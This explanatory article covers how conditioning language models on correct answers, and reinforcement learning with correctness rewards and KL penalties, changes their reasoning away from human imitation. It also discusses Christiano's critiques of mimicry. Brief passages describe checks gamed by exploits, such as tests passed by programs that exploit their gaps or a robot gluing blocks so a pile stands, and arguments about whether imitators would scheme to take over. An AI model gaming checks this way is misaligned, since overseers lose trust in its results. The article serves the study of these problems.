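# Training predictive models to imitate human reasoning by conditioning on correct answers

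## Predicting human text and asking for a correct answer

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Its developers first train it on a very large collection of documents, mostly written by people, until it gives high probability to the words that come next. The result is a predictive model, which learns human mistakes along with human insight. For a question that most people get wrong, its most likely continuation is plausible reasoning followed by the wrong answer.

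One proposed remedy is to condition on correct answers. Conditioning means restricting a probability distribution to the cases where some stated fact holds. Here the fact is that the final answer is right, so the model should produce the reasoning of a person who got the question right rather than that of a person picked at random. A related remedy uses one process to find the best answer by any means and another to write it up as a human would. Both remedies are meant to remove human errors while keeping the reasoning in a form that people can follow.

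### Next-token prediction and the errors it preserves

Language models handle text in tokens, chunks of a few characters each; the word "DEEPSEEK" may come out as D, EEP, SEE, K. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these. Training lowers a number called the loss. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write the standard loss as an average:

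L(q) = E[−log q(t)]

Here t is a text sampled from the distribution of training text, p, and q(t) is the probability the model gives it. A text adds nothing to the loss if the model gave it probability 1, and adds more as that probability falls, becoming very large near 0. The loss is lowest when q = p, meaning the model matches the distribution of human writing exactly.

A model that matches human text exactly also reproduces human errors. In one card puzzle, either Mary holds an ace and another player holds a king, or John holds a queen and another player holds a jack. Sally holds a king. It does not follow that Mary has an ace, because John may have the queen and someone else the jack while Sally also holds a king. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, cite data in which 60% of respondents said that Mary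 has an ace.

Suppose the training text contained this puzzle thousands of times, with the wrong answer in 60% of cases and the right one in 40%. A model that gives the wrong answer probability w has an average loss of −0.6 ln w − 0.4 ln(1 − w), which is smallest at w = 0.6, at about 0.67. A model that gives the right answer 99% of the time reasons better, but its loss is about 2.77, roughly four times as high.

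The remaining 0.67 is a floor that more training cannot lower. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, attributes such floors to information that is relevant to the output but missing from the input. In the puzzle, the missing information is whether the writer is careful or hasty, and conditioning on the correct answer supplies some of it.

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) coined the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that have high probability under the training text. They wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person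 with internet access. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones of the same family, as one would expect if they had learned the training text better. Another possible explanation is that Lin and colleagues had removed questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right, which may have exaggerated its weakness. The models are also old, and Kalai and colleagues note that later stages of training reduce common misconceptions.

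Logical fallacies seem to be more persistent. Richardson and colleagues generated 383 problems on which a psychological theory predicts a specific human error, and gave them to 38 models. Models that ranked higher on a public leaderboard based on user votes were no more accurate on these problems, and a larger share of their wrong answers were the predicted human ones (a correlation of 0.36). The correlation is modest, all the problems were designed to elicit errors, and the newest models date from early 2025. The result therefore describes the kinds of errors those models made and doesn't measure how often current models make errors.

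Some of a predictive model's errors are not copied from human text. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, then by Kalai and colleagues' argument, a model trained only to predict text should invent dates for at least a fifth of birthdays, even if every date in the text is true. GPT-3 likewise gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123, when the correct answer is 152,643. More data and larger models reduce errors like this multiplication mistake, but not mistakes that the text itself contains.

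### Keeping only the essays that got it right

In a hypothetical class, a teacher asks a hundred students to solve the card puzzle and write a short essay explaining the answer. Sixty conclude that Mary has an ace. Forty write "not necessarily"; thirty of them spotted the possibility involving John, and ten misread the question or guessed. Someone who learned to predict all hundred essays would produce sound reasoning 30% of the time. The teacher then throws away the sixty wrong essays. Of the forty left, thirty (75%) contain sound reasoning, and the other ten are right by luck. The remaining essays still read like the work of students, with the same vocabulary and false starts.

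For most questions no such pile exists, and the predictive model stands in for it: a hundred samples from the model are a hundred imagined essays. Some notation makes this precise. Let x be the question, z the trace (the written steps of reasoning that the model produces before its answer, also called a chain of thought), y the answer, and y* the correct answer. Kim, Falet and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning*, write the probability of an answer as a sum over all the traces that could lead to it:

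P(y | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) P(y | x, z)

In the puzzle, P(y* | x) is 0.4. Conditioning on y = y* gives the posterior over traces, P(z | x, y*), which weights each trace in proportion to P(z | x) P(y* | x, z). This distribution describes how the forty successful students reasoned. Some of their steps may still have been false, and Kim and colleagues warn against expecting any trace to contain only true steps.

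### Why written steps help a predictor

Traces would be idle if a model could state the answer equally well at once. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, explain their value by the patchiness of training text. An encyclopaedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but the page on France typically leaves out the climate of the capital. A model that first writes down that the capital is Paris can rely on two associations that were frequent in its training text, in place of one that was rare. With A for what is known, C for what is wanted and B for the stepping stone,

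P(C | A) = Σ_B P(C | B) P(B | A),

provided that A bears on C only through B.

Prystawski and colleagues proved a version of this for a chain of variables in which the learner sees only neighbouring pairs. The learner never sees two distant variables together, so under the proof's assumptions its direct estimate treats every value as equally likely. An estimate made link by link mixes the true probability with that uniform guess, so it is always closer to the truth.

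They then trained small language models on artificial worlds of 100 linked variables and withheld certain pairs from training. When each training sample showed a neighbourhood of closely linked variables, models that generated intermediate values first were clearly more accurate on the withheld pairs. When each sample showed nearly all the variables, the intermediate steps did not substantially improve accuracy. When the neighbourhoods did not follow the real links, the models had no reliable links to chain together. Direct estimates were already close to perfect for variables that had often appeared together in training.

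Steps also get round limits in how a model represents its input. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it returned 2 or 3. Because the model receives tokens, the individual letters are not directly in front of it. DeepSeek-R1, which produces long traces, spelled the word out letter by letter and reached 1. (R1 had further training as well, so the trace may not deserve all the credit.)

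Neither explanation requires the steps to be ones a person would take. In the France example, the steps look human because the associations come from human text. Whether they keep looking human depends on what the developers reward next.

### Rewarding likeness and rewarding correctness

An imitation objective, such as the loss L above, is a training loss that rewards a model for matching what a human would write. In *How common is imitation?*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano observed that much of machine learning imitates people without being called imitation. For example, object recognition systems copy human labellers, and translation systems copy human translators. He found reinforcement learning the most salient exception.

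In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. With a correctness reward, the grade depends only on whether the final answer is right, not on the content of the trace z. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) gives the simplest form of this reward, which is 1 if y is equivalent to y* and 0 otherwise. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes sampling 16 attempts at each question, subtracting the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are right, each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, ignoring a separate reward for formatting.

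Developers often add a term that keeps the model near some earlier version of itself. They measure the distance between the two versions' probability distributions with the KL divergence. KL(P‖Q) is the average of log(P(t)/Q(t)) over texts t sampled from P. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it generally differs from KL(Q‖P). For example, if a model always answers "not necessarily" to the card puzzle, while 40% of people give that answer and 60% give the other, KL(model‖human) is ln(1/0.4), or about 0.92. This is moderate, even though the model never gives an answer that people often give. KL(human‖model) is infinite, because the model assigns zero probability to something people write. Prediction training minimises KL(human‖model), since L(q) equals a constant plus KL(p‖q).

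The penalty in reinforcement learning has the model first. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the combined objective, which training maximises, in a form equivalent to

E[correctness] − β KL(model‖reference),

where β sets the weight of the penalty. DeepSeek used 0.001. At that weight, going from 40% right to always right on the card puzzle would gain 0.6 in expected reward and cost less than 0.001 in penalty. DeepSeek also replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 training steps, so the anchor moved along with the model, and it would be a mistake to read this term as a tie to human writing.

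### Three meanings of "correct"

So far, we have taken y* as given. In practice, "correct" can mean that an answer matches a known one, that it passes an automatic check, or that a person judges it right.

Matching a response to a known answer works for problems somebody has already solved, such as arithmetic, competition mathematics, multiple-choice exams and factual questions with a settled answer. DeepSeek had its models put the final answer to a mathematics problem in a box so that a simple rule could compare it with the answer key. Free-form answers are harder to check because the same quantity can be written in many ways, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a second model that determines whether a response matches the expected answer. The answer key may also be wrong. The research organisation Epoch AI had expert mathematicians write and vet its FrontierMath problems,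 but its June 2026 update still addressed errors in 42% of them, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

An automatic check doesn't require a known answer. Tests can check a new program, and a proof assistant such as Lean, which verifies each step of a formal proof, can confirm a theorem that nobody had proved before. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses Lean this way on 68 conjectures that were open as of August 2026. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, resolved 3% of them. Software tests are much weaker than proofs. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that, among audited coding problems that models often failed, at least 59.4% had tests that reject working solutions. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in the successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, were broken. Tests can also wrongly pass a program that exploits a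 gap in them.

People have to judge essays, advice and answers to ethical questions, for which *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds no ground truth that a machine could check against. Developers commonly train a reward model to predict these judgements and use its scores instead. Human judges disagree even about facts. Two outside checkers differed from Lin and colleagues on 6 to 7% of the answers they reviewed. Judges can also share the misconception at issue. Most respondents to the card puzzle, for example, would mark "Mary has an ace" as correct.

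Majumdar's classification shows where each meaning can apply. For proofs, arithmetic and fully specified code, the question determines what counts as correct. A medical diagnosis also has a correct answer, but the question may not contain enough information to determine it, and y* may become available only after more tests. In creative writing and open-ended advice, correctness depends on taste or circumstance, so there is no fixed y* to condition on. A model can only be conditioned on somebody's approval, and it then produces whatever tends to win that approval.

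### Being right and reasoning as a human would

The two aims are a correct answer and reasoning of a kind a human would produce. They agree on many questions, since much of what people write is correct, but they conflict on the card puzzle. A perfect imitator would say 60% of the time that Mary has an ace, while a model that maximized a reward for correctness would never say it.

Predicting human text and asking for a correct answer can favor different reasoning traces even when the answer is right. A program could solve the card puzzle by listing every possible deal and striking out those that break a premise, which is sound but not how people at a card table think. DeepSeek's researchers wanted to leave room for such methods. They argued that copying human thought caps a model's performance and rules out "superior, non-human-like reasoning pathways". Their experimental model R1-Zero, trained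 by reinforcement learning without human demonstrations of reasoning, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on an American mathematics competition, above the average human entrant. Its traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

Educational researchers have met the same conflict while trying to get models to make students' mistakes. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model cannot "unknow" an expert's method once it has learned it, so expert habits shape its reasoning even when it is told to act as a novice. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) compared model output with records of real learners talking through problems, and found that the models' reasoning was fluent and appropriate but lacked the learners' fragments, doubts and errors. *StudentSim* (2026) calls the same difficulty a "competence paradox".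 Much of this evidence comes from prompting off-the-shelf models, many of which had been trained to be helpful and accurate after they learned to predict text. A model trained only to predict text might imitate a struggling student better.

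## Theory: what filtering by correctness does to human reasoning

Suppose a model perfectly predicts human text, including text written by struggling students and lucky guessers. Suppose also that people answer a certain kind of question in three ways. Thirty per cent use a sound method and get the right answer 90% of the time, failing only when they make a slip. Sixty per cent use a shortcut that works 40% of the time. The remaining 10% pick one of four options at random and are right 25% of the time. With these hypothetical figures, we can calculate how the mix of human reasoning changes when a developer keeps only the attempts that reached the right answer.

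### Conditioning once

With the total probability of success as the divisor, the posterior over traces is:

P(z | x, y*) = P(z | x) P(y* | x, z) / P(y* | x)

In the example, 27% of all attempts reach the right answer by sound reasoning (0.3 × 0.9), 24% by the shortcut, and 2.5% by lucky guesses. These add up to 53.5% of all attempts, so the correct attempts are about 50% sound reasoning, 45% shortcut and 5% guessing.

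So the conditioned model always gives the right answer, but its reasoning is unsound about half the time. The card puzzle essays did better, with 75% sound, because few students with a bad method got the right answer by chance. The filter favors one method over another only if it succeeds more often. For the model, filtering multiplied the odds of the sound method against the shortcut by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, which raised them from 1:2 to 9:8. If the shortcut had worked as often as the sound method, the odds would have stayed at 1:2.

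This distribution is easier to write down than to sample from. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) explain in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* that to write a trace conditioned on success, a language model would have to weight each possible next token by the chance that a text continuing that way ends in the right answer. Calculating that chance exactly means summing over every possible continuation, and there are far too many. The crude alternative is rejection sampling, which means letting the model write whole attempts and throwing away the wrong ones.

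### Training on the posterior

Developers would rather have a model that reasons this way without the discarded attempts, so they adjust its parameters to raise log P(y* | x). The gradient, written ∇, is the direction of change in the parameters that raises this quantity fastest. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, derive it for the case where the parameters affect the trace but not the step from trace to answer:

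∇ log P(y* | x) = Σ_z P(y* | x, z) ∇P(z | x) / P(y* | x) = Σ_z P(z | x, y*) ∇ log P(z | x)

The second step uses the identity ∇P = P ∇ log P. The result is the gradient that ordinary imitation training would use for each trace, averaged over the posterior. Raising the probability of a correct answer is therefore equivalent to imitating the people who answered correctly. Phan and colleagues built a training method, TRICE, on this gradient, and they interpret the older method STaR as a biased approximation to it. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) distinguishes this P(y* | x), which sums over all traces, from the probability that the same model gives y* when it answers without a trace.

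Suppose the model has one adjustable score for each of the three methods and chooses a method with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. The gradient for each score is the method's share of the successes minus its current share, which is +0.20 for the sound method, −0.15 for the shortcut and −0.05 for guessing. The gradients are all zero only when every method still in use succeeds equally often, because conditioning then leaves the mix unchanged.

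Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises P(y* | x) rather than its logarithm. For a single question, the two gradients point the same way, but the ordinary gradient equals the logarithm's gradient multiplied by P(y* | x). Across many questions, this changes what the model learns first. Using the logarithm multiplies the ordinary gradient by 2 for a question the model gets right half the time, and by 1,000 for one it gets right once in a thousand attempts. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes ordinary reinforcement learning as a first-order approximation to maximising the likelihood of success. According to *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025), training on correct answers found by rejection sampling comes close to maximising the logarithm, while GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, maximises something close to the arcsine of the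 square root of P(y* | x).

### Why repetition turns conditioning into maximisation

We now retrain the model on the surviving traces, so that it uses the three methods in the proportions 50, 45 and 5. We then give it new questions of the same kind, on which each method succeeds as often as before, and filter again.

| Rounds of filtering | Sound (%) | Shortcut (%) | Guess (%) | Right on new questions (%) |
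|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 60 | 10 | 53.5 |
| 1 | 50 | 45 | 5 | 64.5 |
| 2 | 70 | 28 | 2 | 74.9 |
| 3 | 85 | 15 | under 1 | 82.2 |
| 4 | 93 | 7 | under 1 | 86.3 |
| 5 | 97 | 3 | under 1 | 88.3 |

Each round multiplies a method's share by its success rate s, before rescaling, so after n rounds the share is proportional to P(z | x) sⁿ. The odds of the sound method against the shortcut grow by a factor of 2.25 each round and reach about 29 to 1 after five. Filtering for n rounds gives the reasoning of somebody who used the same method on n questions and got them all right. Very few people would manage that on five questions with a shortcut that fails 60% of the time.

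As n grows, only the method with the highest success rate is left. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021) prove a general result of this kind in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*. Their algorithm samples from the current policy (the model's rule for choosing what to do), fits a new policy to the samples weighted by reward, and repeats the process from the new policy. It converges to the best possible policy if there is no function approximation, which roughly means that the policy can set each probability separately. A neural network can't do this because its probabilities depend on shared parameters.

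Maximisation favours methods that succeed, even if they aren't sound. If the example also included a trick that only 1% of people use and that works 99% of the time for reasons nobody could defend, the trick's share relative to the sound method's would grow by only 10% a round, but it would overtake the sound method in round 36. Human habits set the starting shares, which affect how long this takes but not which method eventually becomes dominant, unless a method starts at exactly zero.

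All this depends on the questions being new. Suppose the developer filters complete written traces for one fixed question, and each trace determines its answer. A correct trace is still correct when the model copies it, so the second filter removes nothing and the mix stays at 50, 45 and 5. *RL's Razor* (2025) treats reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward as this alternation of rejection sampling and refitting. It shows that, with exact refitting, the process converges to the always-right policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model.

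The two results are compatible, and which one applies depends on whether the model can distinguish the cases where the shortcut works from those where it fails. On a fixed question, it can memorise traces in which the shortcut happened to work. On new questions, it can't predict whether the shortcut will work, so it can fail less often only by using the shortcut less. Real training covers many questions and repeats some of them, so it probably involves both memorising traces and using the shortcut less. The theory alone therefore can't narrow the shortcut's final share further than between 0% and 45%.

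### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Conditioning is also the solution to the KL-penalised objective introduced earlier. Let p be the predictive model, which serves as the reference, q the model being trained, r(t) the reward for a text t, and β again the weight of the penalty.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show which q does best. Define a target distribution π(t) = p(t) exp(r(t)/β) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

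log(q/π) = log(q/p) − r/β + log Z.

Averaging this over texts from q and multiplying by β turns the objective into

E_q[r] − β KL(q‖p) = β log Z − β KL(q‖π).

Z does not depend on q, so the developer's best choice is q = π, which makes the last term zero. Korbak and colleagues interpret π as a Bayesian posterior with prior p and evidence exp(r/β). Repeated filtering has the same form. After n rounds, the shares P(z | x) sⁿ are the optimum for a reward of log s with β = 1/n, so the penalty is one fifth as heavy for five rounds as for one.

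With a correctness reward of 1 or 0, the target multiplies the probability of every right text by e^(1/β), leaves the wrong texts unchanged, and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. In the three-method example, β = 1 gives 76% right answers, with the sound method used 40% of the time and the shortcut 53%. At β = 0.5, 89% of answers are right, and at β = 0.1 only about one in 25,000 is wrong. As β goes to zero, the probability of the wrong texts goes to zero, while the right ones keep their probabilities relative to one another. The limit is the predictor conditioned on success, which uses the sound method 50% of the time, the shortcut 45% and the third method 5%. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) prove this limit in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* and note that, of all distributions that are always right, it is the closest to the original model.

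*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) points out that when β is zero, every distribution over texts with the right answer earns the same perfect score, even one that repeats a single text. In the example, a model could write only successful sound reasoning, only lucky guesses, or a page of gibberish followed by the right answer. Any positive β breaks the tie by penalizing KL divergence from the predictor. That divergence is 0.9 bits for the conditioned human mix, 1.9 for successful sound reasoning alone, and 5.3 for lucky guesses alone. The penalty therefore favors the mix, which is 45% shortcut, over consistently sound reasoning, so it preserves the bad habits in human reasoning too.

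A small β gives little protection against methods no person would use. Suppose the predictor gives such a method a probability of one in a billion. Switching to it entirely produces a KL divergence from the predictor of about 21 nats, so at β = 0.001, the weight used to train DeepSeek-R1, the penalty is about 0.02. If the network can't reach the mix of human methods conditioned on correct answers, as on new questions, an accuracy gain of more than about two percentage points outweighs this penalty.

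Removing the penalty doesn't necessarily make a model drift away from human writing. In a small experiment, Hu and colleagues asked a language model for random whole numbers up to 100, and it strongly favoured some of them. They then trained it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and rewarded all valid numbers equally. The model learned to give valid numbers but kept favouring the same ones, because the reward didn't favour any valid number over another. Training it directly to match the uniform distribution cut the KL divergence from 3.37 to about 0.0001. Similarly, a model that starts out writing like a human may continue to do so, but the reward won't correct it if something else in training changes how it writes.

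### What it costs to condition on a rare success

The distance between the conditioned model and the original has a simple formula. Conditioning divides the probability of every right text by the same number, P(y* | x), so the log-ratio of the two distributions is the same for every text that the conditioned model can write:

KL(conditioned‖original) = −log P(y* | x)

The 0.92 from the card puzzle is an example of this. The divergence is about 10 bits for a question that the predictor gets right once in 1,000 attempts, and about 20 bits for one it gets right once in a million. Accepting some errors reduces the divergence only slightly, since by Dymetman's formula for partial success, going from one in 1,000 to 90% right still requires 8.5 bits.

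Plain sampling needs 1/P(y* | x) attempts on average to produce a correct answer, as Phan and colleagues note, so each additional bit doubles the expected number of attempts. Ten bits means about 1,000 attempts, and 20 bits means about a million. If each attempt at a question has a one-in-1,000 chance of success, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 attempts will all fail. With only 16 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1.6%, and these methods learn nothing from a question with no successful attempts.

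*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* makes the shortfall exact with the expansion

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …],

where p is the chance of success and (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that k attempts all fail. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the leading term, and averaging over the successes among N attempts recovers the first N terms. For the version that people use in practice, *SERA* (2026) finds that the expected learning signal is the full gradient of log p multiplied by 1 − (1 − p)^(N−1). At one in 1,000 and 16 attempts this is about 1.5%, whereas at even odds it is almost 100%. The remedy in *SERA* is to give more of a fixed budget of attempts to the questions with the lowest success rates.

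Ten bits is a small divergence for a long text. Over a trace of 1,000 tokens it averages 0.01 bits per token, so each sentence could look ordinary even if only one person in 1,000 would write the whole text. The quality of the reasoning depends on what else could have produced the right answer. Suppose one person in 1,000 knows the sound method, with its 90% success rate, and everybody else guesses. If there are 1,000 equally likely answers to guess from, 47% of the correct attempts contain sound reasoning. If there are four, only 0.4% do, because lucky guessers far outnumber the experts. Conditioning on rare successes is therefore worthwhile when the answer is hard to guess. Even then, the most likely author of a right answer may be a machine, if the predictor has also learned from machine-written text.

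### When a network cannot match the target

So far q could be any distribution. A trained network can only produce the distributions that some setting of its parameters allows, and the conditioned predictor may not be among them. Dymetman shows what can go wrong in a toy model with three possible tokens and texts three tokens long. A text counts as right if its first and last tokens match, so nine of the 27 possible texts are right, and the original model produces a right text about 35% of the time. The model being trained predicts each token only from the one before it. Its choice of third token therefore can't depend directly on the first, much as the three-method model has no information about whether the shortcut will work on a new question.

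Dymetman then trained this model with smaller and smaller KL penalties. At β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on three texts: 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, it produced 000 97% of the time. By then it was almost always correct, but it had effectively stopped producing six correct texts that make up about 49% of the conditioned distribution. As on the card puzzle, a KL divergence with the trained model as its first argument stays moderate even when that model leaves out common answers. Reversing the direction kept the model much closer to the target's full range, but only 39% of its texts were correct. Dymetman presents the concentration on a few texts as a qualitative prediction for larger models, not a theorem.

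Kruszewski and colleagues found the same trade-off in a small but real language model that writes proofs in Lean. They trained it on about 10,000 problems and tested it on 200 others. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty made the model much more likely to prove a theorem at the first attempt, but the original model overtook it when each had 16 attempts. On one problem the trained model wrote 16 identical proofs. A strong penalty (β = 0.1) and a training method that leans towards the reversed KL both kept more variety, but each raised the success rate on fewer problems. This was a single model, and Lean proofs are not human prose, but the result suggests that a network trained on correctness may keep one or two of the ways people solve a problem and lose the others, even when the ideal solution would keep them all.

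Equations about the best possible model can also mislead about which training method works best. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to train a language model on pairs of texts in which people preferred one text to the other. A developer can fit the model to these preferences directly, or first fit a reward model to them and then use reinforcement learning. The paper proves that both methods produce the same model if optimisation is exact and the reward model and the language model can express the same functions. But in a summarisation experiment with the same data, starting model and optimiser, the method with a reward model did clearly better, both in GPT-4o's judgement and on the objective that the two methods supposedly share.

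Their preferred explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the model writing the summaries picked out good ones about as well as a reward model of equal size. Learning a simple judge first would then narrow the search to models that do well by simple standards. They also found evidence against several rival explanations being sufficient on their own, though they tested only one task with fairly small models. If they are right, a correctness check could help training in a way that the formula for the posterior doesn't capture, since the formula is the same whether the check is simple or complicated.

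According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), adding an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance. But a model stopped early has not reached the optimum in the derivation, p exp(r/β), and isn't guaranteed to be near it. Korbak and colleagues concede that their Bayesian account also doesn't explain why, in one set of experiments, the reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence throughout training.

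The calculations also start from a list of methods with known success rates, which nobody has for a trained network. An accuracy of 53.5% could come from the mix in the example or from a model that never guesses and uses the sound method 27% of the time and the shortcut the other 73%. To find out which, someone has to read the traces and check the steps.

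## Theory: when copying a human is safe and when the copy fails

Keeping a model close to human behaviour may also make it safer, because a model that does only what a person would do should be no more dangerous than that person. But this holds only if the copy is good. Some models can't copy a person exactly, and their closest copy may be useless or harmful.

### The case for a copycat

Christiano's essay *Against mimicry*, on Arbital, opens with the argument for mimicry. He describes a "copycat", an agent that predicts what its user would do in its situation and then does that. It's easy to see why such an agent won't hatch an elaborate scheme to take over the world unless its user would.

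He thinks three obvious objections have answers. The first is that a person is never in the machine's position, but a person can operate the machine by remote control, and the machine can copy those commands. The second is that a person may be bad at the task, but the person could do it with the help of a simpler AI system, and the machine would then copy the two working together. The third is that predicting people seems a roundabout way to get things done, but a predictor can use an ordinary planning algorithm whenever that helps it guess which plan a person would follow.

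Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply the same reasoning to human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everybody die if they did. A system that did both would be a very bad imitation, because it would be easy to tell apart from any human. Since training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, they want a highly rigorous argument from anyone who claims that a highly advanced imitator would do this. Their reasoning covers only things that people don't do, so it doesn't rule out fraud, which a faithful copy of a fraudster would still commit.

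### The robot that copies only the failures

Christiano's main objection is that copying a human can fail when the machine can't match the human's performance. Suppose a human is teaching a robot to stack blocks. The human takes about three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time, and the pile collapses the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can drop them almost exactly as the human does. By many natural measures of similarity, the robot that copies the human best drops the blocks every time.

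Christiano doesn't calculate the distances. For illustration, suppose the human stacks the blocks slowly once in a million attempts. The table compares two robots, with KL divergence in nats (the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits).

| Measure | Always fails | Always stacks slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of matching the human on one attempt | 5% | 0.0001% |
| KL(robot‖human) | 3.0 | 13.8 |
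| Best accuracy at telling robot from human | 97.5% | 99.99995% |
| KL(robot‖human who succeeded) | infinite | 13.8 |

The robot that always fails is closer to the human on every measure that counts the human's failures. Mixing the two behaviours barely helps, because the mix with the lowest KL(robot‖human) keeps the human's ratio of 50,000 failures to one slow stack.

Reversing the divergence doesn't help either. KL(human‖robot), the direction that prediction training minimises, is infinite for all these robots because the human stacks quickly 95% of the time and they never do. Giving the robot a small fixed chance of stacking quickly would make the divergence finite, but it would still be lowest when the robot failed 50,000 times for every time it stacked slowly.

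Conditioning on success removes the failures from the human's record, leaving fast stacks and about one slow stack in 950,000. The robot can't stack quickly, so it can copy only the slow stacks. Slow stacking is still 13.8 nats from the human's behaviour, but always failing is now infinitely far from it.

A correctness reward with a KL penalty has a similar effect if the penalty weight β is small enough. With a reward of 1 for a standing pile, the best robot stacks the blocks in 0.3% of attempts at β = 0.2, 31% at β = 0.1, and over 99.9% at β = 0.05.

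Reasoning traces can present the same problem. An expert might immediately see why a theorem holds and prove it in two lines. A model that lacks the insight could write two confident lines that prove nothing, or it could work through forty cases. The two bad lines look more like the expert's writing, but conditioning on a valid proof makes the model more likely to work through the cases.

The remedy works only if slow stacking has some probability. In Christiano's version the human never does it, so conditioning on success would leave nothing for the robot to copy. A learned predictor seldom assigns anything a probability of exactly zero, but the small number it assigns reflects its own uncertainty rather than anything the human does. The remedy also depends on what the check tests. If the human glued the blocks together once in 100,000 attempts and the robot could do the same, a check that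 tested only whether the pile stood would result in the conditioned robot using glue ten times as often as it stacked slowly.

A robot that drops blocks is useless but harmless. If the human were instead a surgeon who lost 5% of patients, the closest copy could be a machine that lost nearly all of them. Christiano concludes that imitation doesn't guarantee that the agent will do only what its user would do, and that we shouldn't even want this guarantee, because the behaviour we want from the robot is something the human never does. He says the obvious alternative is to maximise a score, such as a rater's judgement of how well the robot reproduced the intended behaviour. (A later proposal takes the score from a debate between two models.) He still thought it worth trying to fix imitation, because maximisation has problems too.

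### When imitation is harder than the task

In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano argues that imitation need not stop at human ability, since the people who give the demonstrations can use AI systems themselves. He therefore disagrees with some researchers who dismiss imitation because they expect such a limit. He thinks the key problem is that learning to imitate is often harder than reaching the same goal by other means. For example, a program can beat a chess champion just by playing good moves, but to imitate her it would also have to reproduce her favourite openings and her blunders.

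If developers can't imitate a human exactly, they have to settle for an approximation, and Christiano has argued that the approximation may lose the properties that made the original worth copying. For example, a robot arm could follow a person's reach for a glass to within two centimetres and still miss the glass. Prediction loss has a similar weakness because it doesn't measure how much each token matters. A wrong minus sign in a proof may add no more to the loss than an unusual adjective, though only the wrong sign invalidates the proof.

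He has also pointed out that choosing each next piece of a text can be harder than producing a complete answer. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) gives an example. The internet probably contains a list in which each entry gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes themselves. A person can write an entry by picking 61 and 53, multiplying them, and putting down 3,233, 61, 53. A model that reads from left to right has to factor 3,233 to predict the rest. This is easy with four digits, but if the writer multiplies two well-chosen primes with hundreds of digits each, nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to factor the product.

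Mathematicians often work out a proof on scratch paper and then write it up with the ending in mind, so the opening line may be hard to predict for anyone who hasn't found the proof. A model trained only to imitate has to follow the order of the human text, even when the human spent hours preparing it, while a model with a correctness reward can work in any order that helps.

Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that predicting text is harder than being a human. Commenters objected that this depends on how well the model has to predict. Nobody can predict internet text near-perfectly, but a model might pass for a typical writer while predicting much less accurately. One reviewer of the essay noted that Yudkowsky defended a narrower claim in the comments, that being human isn't enough to do the predictor's task. The prime number example supports the narrower claim, which is all that Christiano's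 point requires.

### Meeting halfway

In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano suggests that the human should do the task in a way the machine can copy. His scheme is a game with three players.

- Hugh, the human, must always succeed at the task. Within that limit, he tries to make his work look like Arthur's.
- Arthur, an AI system, knows nothing about the task. It earns a reward when Eva mistakes its work for Hugh's.
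- Eva, a second AI system, earns a reward for telling their work apart. In one version Eva sees an output from each of them and gets 1 for a correct guess and −1 for a wrong one, while Arthur gets the opposite.

The scheme extends generative adversarial networks, in which one network imitates real examples and another tries to spot the imitations. In those networks the real examples are fixed, whereas Hugh can change what he does.

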